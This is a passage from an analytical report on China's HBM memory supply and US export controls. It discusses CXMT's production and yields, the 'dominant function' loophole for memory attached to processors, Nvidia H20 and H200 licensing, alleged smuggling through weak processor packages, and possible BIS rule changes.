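The 240,000 chips in Epoch AI's total are Ascend 950DTs with four stacks each, so they contain about 960,000 working stacks. CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, would have to produce more than that, because some chips fail in packaging and Epoch AI assigns a quarter of CXMT's output to other chip designers. Their combined output would probably be below the 2 million stacks that Patel and colleagues expected. The two chip totals are close mainly because a 950DT needs half as many stacks as a 910C.

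If Grunewald and Akula's 7 million "dies" are stacks, their forecast is three and a half times SemiAnalysis's. If they are single dies, they are enough for 875,000 stacks, fairly close to Epoch AI's figure. Their production number may therefore be reasonable and their chip number far too high.

Late in 2026 CXMT was only starting to make HBM3E, the generation that Nvidia's H200 uses. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that it had begun production in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* described this as risk production, which is early manufacturing before a process is fully proven, with mass production possible in 2027.

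The most detailed account is Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), published on 28 October and based on two unnamed people familiar with the plans. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. 20% to 30% of its HBM3E met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, so CXMT would have to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many units to get the same number of good ones. One of the people expected CXMT's HBM3E to cost more than foreign equivalents. CXMT was going ahead anyway because Chinese chipmakers couldn't get enough memory to expand production.

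One source told Reuters that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. That would still be a large improvement on the HBM2E in the stockpile, but it might not be enough for Huawei's newest design. Four stacks at HBM3's maximum speed provide about 3.3 terabytes per second, while Huawei advertises 4 terabytes per second for the 950DT.

Little of this memory could have reached a finished chip in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to completing an Ascend, so memory that went into production in November or December would be in finished chips in the spring of 2027. Its estimate of 240,000 chips for 2026 depends on CXMT and XMC having made other HBM in volume earlier in the year, which is doubtful. Downing (2026) wrote in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese maker had yet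 reached volume production. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name, but nobody had identified the manufacturer.

Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM production to rise steeply. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. On those figures, Nvidia would have about 11 times as much usable HBM in 2028 as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, down from 73 times in 2026.

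## Memory already packaged with a processor, 2025 to 2026

As the stockpile ran down, Chinese companies could still get foreign HBM that came attached to a processor, because the December 2024 rule excluded it from 3A090.c. SemiAnalysis alleged in April 2025 that companies were using the exclusion to move HBM into China on processors that nobody wanted, and The Information described a similar trade in November 2026. BIS tightened its rules for chip manufacturers and packaging companies in January 2025 and again in November 2026, but neither rule removes the exclusion.

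### How the exclusion works

How the rule treats a package that contains both HBM and a logic chip depends on what the logic chip does. If the package's "dominant function" is processing, 3A090.c doesn't apply and the exporter classifies the package as a processor. If the logic chip is only a control interface, which passes data in and out of the memory, the package counts as HBM and the cutoff of 2 GB/s per mm² applies.

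For processors, the Bureau of Industry and Security used only measures of computing. In December 2024 a data-centre chip needed a licence for China if it met any of these conditions:

- a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2

A processor below all three could carry any amount of HBM of any generation. The seller needed a licence only if some other restriction applied, such as one on the buyer.

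BIS said it was concerned about HBM sold as a stand-alone product. Once a company had built the memory into something else, BIS considered the controls on that product "sufficient". This is right for a chip like the H100, which needs a licence anyway. It is much less convincing when the processor is weak, because limits on computing speed don't address two cases. Fast memory can make a slow processor useful for AI, and a buyer may want only the memory and throw the processor away.

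BIS kept stand-alone HBM out of the exceptions for less powerful processors because it was concerned about diversion, but it wrote that incorporating the memory into another product resolved the concern. That holds only if the memory stays in the product. As a result, a packaging company in Taiwan can attach HBM3E to a weak processor and send it to China without accounting for any of the memory, even though a supplier using License Exception HBM must account for nearly every stack of older HBM2.

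The exclusion applies only if processing is the package's dominant function, but BIS did not define "dominant function". Under a test based on cost, even genuine AI processors would be close to failing, since HBM makes up about half the cost of an H100. A test based on what the device does when switched on would be easier to apply, but a useless processor would pass it. BIS could also ask why the customer is buying the package, which would catch those who want it only for the memory but would require evidence about the customer.

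### Nvidia's H20 and H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the October 2023 limits on processors. Its TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 limit. Its die measures about 814 mm², which gives a performance density of 2.9, below the limit of 3.2 for chips with that TPP. The finished chip needed no licence in December 2024, although its HBM3 would have needed one if Nvidia had sold it separately, and is too dense for License Exception HBM.

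The H20 has about 15% of the H100's computing speed but more memory bandwidth (4,000 GB/s compared with 3,350 GB/s). For a single user, it could in theory run Llama-3 8B at 250 tokens per second, compared with about 210 on an H100. According to CSIS, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI thought the H20 was poor value for training leading models but not for running them, and recommended banning its export.

CSIS was right that the H20 remained legal to export, but it gave the wrong reason. It argued that the H20's memory was exempt because it is "permanently affixed" to a logic chip, citing the sentence in 3A090.c that uses that phrase. But that sentence brings permanently affixed HBM into the control when the logic chip is only a control interface. The H20 was exempt under the preceding sentence of 3A090.c because its dominant function is processing. On CSIS's reading, a seller could exempt any HBM stack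 by permanently affixing it to a logic chip.

The exemption lasted four months. In an April 2025 filing, Nvidia told investors that the government now required a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its bandwidth for exchanging data with other chips, or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected the change to cost it up to $5.5 billion. Unlike under the 2024 approach, memory bandwidth could now make a finished processor subject to a licence. The government imposed this requirement by notifying Nvidia, without adding a memory threshold to 3A090.

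The US government soon changed course, and Nvidia announced in July 2025 that officials had assured it of licences for the H20. In August President Trump confirmed that the government would take 15% of the revenue. In December he said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. Nvidia said in late February 2026 that the government had approved small quantities of the H200, but it had not yet earned any revenue from them.

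A Chinese company could therefore get a more sympathetic review if it applied to buy an H200, which contains six stacks of HBM3E, than if it applied to buy one of those stacks. This fits better with BIS's stated aim of slowing Chinese production of AI chips than with an aim of keeping fast memory out of China, because a company that buys an H200 still relies on Nvidia.

### The allegation against Taiwanese companies

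The SemiAnalysis article that gave the figure of 13 million stacks also alleged that Samsung's HBM2E was still reaching China after the controls began. By its account, the memory passed through three companies:

- CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, shipped the stacks to Faraday, a Taiwanese company that designs chips for other firms.
- Faraday had the packaging company SPIL combine them with a cheap logic die made on a 16-nanometre process.
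- Faraday then sent the packages to China, where buyers recovered the memory.

SemiAnalysis believed the companies had made the packages easy to take apart. It also noted that CoAsia's revenue had jumped since the start of 2025, just after the controls took effect. This suggests that CoAsia may have kept its mainland HBM customers, since losing them might be expected to reduce its sales. But revenue figures can't establish what CoAsia sold or where the products ended up, and SemiAnalysis, writing in mid-April, had only a few months of sales to examine.

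*Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* (Amir, 2026) reports that Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei. Faraday's president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times that HBM could not be recovered in the way SemiAnalysis had described. The later reports from Shenzhen contradict his claim, at least for other companies' packages.

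SemiAnalysis called these shipments "technically allowed", which was probably too generous to the companies. If the customers wanted only the memory, and the packages were made easy to take apart for that reason, it is hard to see how processing was the packages' dominant function. If customers actually used the processors, the shipments were lawful, but the main allegation was wrong.

Amir reports that by September 2025 Patel and colleagues believed the flow through CoAsia and Faraday had stopped. In February 2026 Grunewald and Akula still thought the problem appeared contained. Publicity may have ended the flow, since established Taiwanese companies have a lot to lose from US sanctions. But the rule hadn't changed, and a smaller company with less to lose could try the same thing.

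### The reports of November 2026

The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* reported that smugglers had begun to adopt the technique. One of them runs what looks like an ordinary chip design firm. Stan says its processors are too weak for any data centre to buy, but they give the firm a reason to order HBM. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach memory from Samsung and SK Hynix to them, and the firm ships the packages to Hong Kong as processors. Couriers and commuters carry the packages into mainland China, where workshops remove the memory, damaging many of the stacks.

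The trip from Hong Kong to the mainland makes little difference under US law. Morrison Foerster notes that US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if the packages needed a licence, they needed it before they reached Hong Kong. The couriers may be avoiding Chinese customs.

The new reports also describe better memory, HBM3E, which has up to 2.7 times the bandwidth per stack of the HBM2E in SemiAnalysis's allegation. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one HBM3E unit cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. At that price, four stacks would cost $16,000, more than 40% of Huawei's September quote for an entire Ascend 950DT card. With margins like these, smugglers can ruin a lot of memory and still make a profit. But the price also suggests that they were bringing in far too little to meet demand, even allowing for the general rise in memory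 prices.

According to the report, Huawei told some customers that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, would mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which neither supplier can legally sell to Huawei. Huawei is unlikely to plan a major product this way unless it expects a substantial supply, though it may also be exaggerating to keep its customers.

The reporting is good evidence that the trade exists, but not of how large it is. The Information spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and other people familiar with the supply chain. Their accounts fit the scarcity of HBM in China and resemble what SemiAnalysis had described 18 months earlier. But Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* shows that the detailed description of the method comes from one smuggler. Amir points out that the report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives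 no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. The many articles that followed mostly repeat The Information's account, so they shouldn't count as confirmation.

In its modelling, Epoch AI assumes that smuggled HBM would supply about 80,000 Huawei chips in 2026, or about a tenth of the Huawei chips with HBM that year.

Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix added that it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. Both statements could be true even if their memory is reaching Huawei through other companies. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that the research firm TechInsights found parts from both suppliers in several samples of the Ascend 910C. The HBM was an older generation and could have come from the stockpile. A Huawei chip with Korean HBM3E would be much stronger evidence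 of smuggling, because the stockpile was mainly HBM2E.

This is probably illegal, although Tom's Hardware asks whether it is smuggling at all if it is technically legal. Amir objects that processing can hardly be the dominant function of a package whose value lies almost entirely in its memory. A seller who knows that the memory is going to Huawei also risks violating the Entity List restrictions, however BIS classifies the package. Enforcement is difficult because a customs officer sees a working processor with a plausible export code, and BIS would have to prove what the seller knew.

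### Warnings to suppliers and packaging companies

Grunewald and Akula wanted BIS to issue guidance on the warning signs of this trade, which BIS calls red flags. An exporter that notices a red flag must resolve it before completing the sale. The December 2024 rule added eight, including one for a basic chip factory that orders equipment meant for advanced production. BIS could add another for a little-known design firm that wants to attach expensive HBM to a processor with no obvious market.

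A warning would place little burden on honest companies. It wouldn't stop a packaging company that knowingly takes part in the scheme, but it would make it harder for a packaging company to claim that it had no reason to suspect anything. That matters because the foreign direct product rule depends partly on what the seller knew or should have known. CSIS notes that BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, so it relies on companies to do much of the checking.

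Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are probably in a better position to stop it than the packaging companies, because they make almost all HBM. They can sell HBM to a Korean or Taiwanese design firm without a licence, but they could ask what the processor is for, who will buy it, and why it needs HBM3E. HBM is in such short supply that they would lose little by turning down a suspicious customer.

### A memory test for finished chips

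BIS could also require a licence for processors whose memory bandwidth exceeds a threshold. The government has twice used memory bandwidth as a criterion for finished chips, in the H20 requirement and in the January 2026 rule, but both measures concern powerful AI hardware. A package with three HBM3E stacks has at most 3,762 GB/s, less than the H20's 4,000, so the H20 requirement wouldn't cover it on memory bandwidth alone. A much lower threshold would cover it, but would also cover high-end gaming cards unless BIS counted only HBM.

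Dividing memory bandwidth by computing performance would separate the suspicious packages more clearly. The last row of the table is a made-up example with one HBM3E stack and a very weak processor.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Bandwidth per unit of TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 GB/s | 0.21 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s | 0.30 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | 1.69 |
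| Weak processor with HBM3E | 50 | 1,254 GB/s | 25 |

With a limit of 2, all three Nvidia chips would pass and the weak processor would fail. A smuggler could switch to a better processor, but with one HBM3E stack it would need a TPP of at least 627, about an eighth of the A100's. That would raise the smuggler's costs but might not end the trade, given the price of the memory. Some network processors and programmable chips also combine HBM with modest computing power for legitimate reasons, so BIS would need a way to license them quickly.

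Defining "dominant function" more strictly would help, but BIS would also have to apply the density test to the memory stack alone. Otherwise, a package that lost the exclusion could still fall below the density threshold. A package with a single HBM3E stack would do so if it were larger than 627 mm², or about 25 mm on each side.

### Whether the 2025 and 2026 rules reach these chips

BIS wrote its January 2025 due-diligence rule after TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, unknowingly made processors for Huawei. The rule applies to logic chips made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a finer one, or with non-planar transistors. BIS presumes these chips are powerful data-centre processors under 3A090.a and therefore need a licence. BIS drops the presumption if it has approved or authorised the chip's designer. It also does so if an approved packaging company, or a chip manufacturer that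 does its own packaging outside Macau and the D:5 countries, confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

The presumption would apply to the 16-nanometre die in SemiAnalysis's account but could easily be overcome. Nvidia's P100, a large data-centre processor made on a 16-nanometre process, has only 15.3 billion transistors, and a throwaway processor would have far fewer. The rule distinguishes between chips with and without HBM only above 30 billion transistors. The limit stays at 30 billion for chips with HBM but rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for chips without it. The presumption wouldn't apply to a processor made on a 28-nanometre process with planar transistors.

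Under the January 2025 rule, carrying HBM does not make a weak processor subject to control. The rule does require an unknown designer using a 16-nanometre process to find a packaging company that will vouch for the chip, which creates a record for investigators. But the company only has to be truthful about the number of transistors, which a smuggler has no need to lie about.

The November 2026 rule makes the presumption harder to overcome. According to Morrison Foerster, it narrows the options for manufacturers and packaging companies when BIS hasn't approved or authorised the designer, and the effect depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. As a side effect, some weak processors with HBM could now need a licence only because nobody can rebut the presumption for their designer. This wouldn't affect chips made on older processes.

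None of the November rule's main changes is a memory test. The control on remote access explicitly excludes 3A090.c and measures a data centre by its total TPP. BIS filed the rule on 16 November, less than two weeks after the smuggling reports, so the agency probably had no time to respond to them. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.
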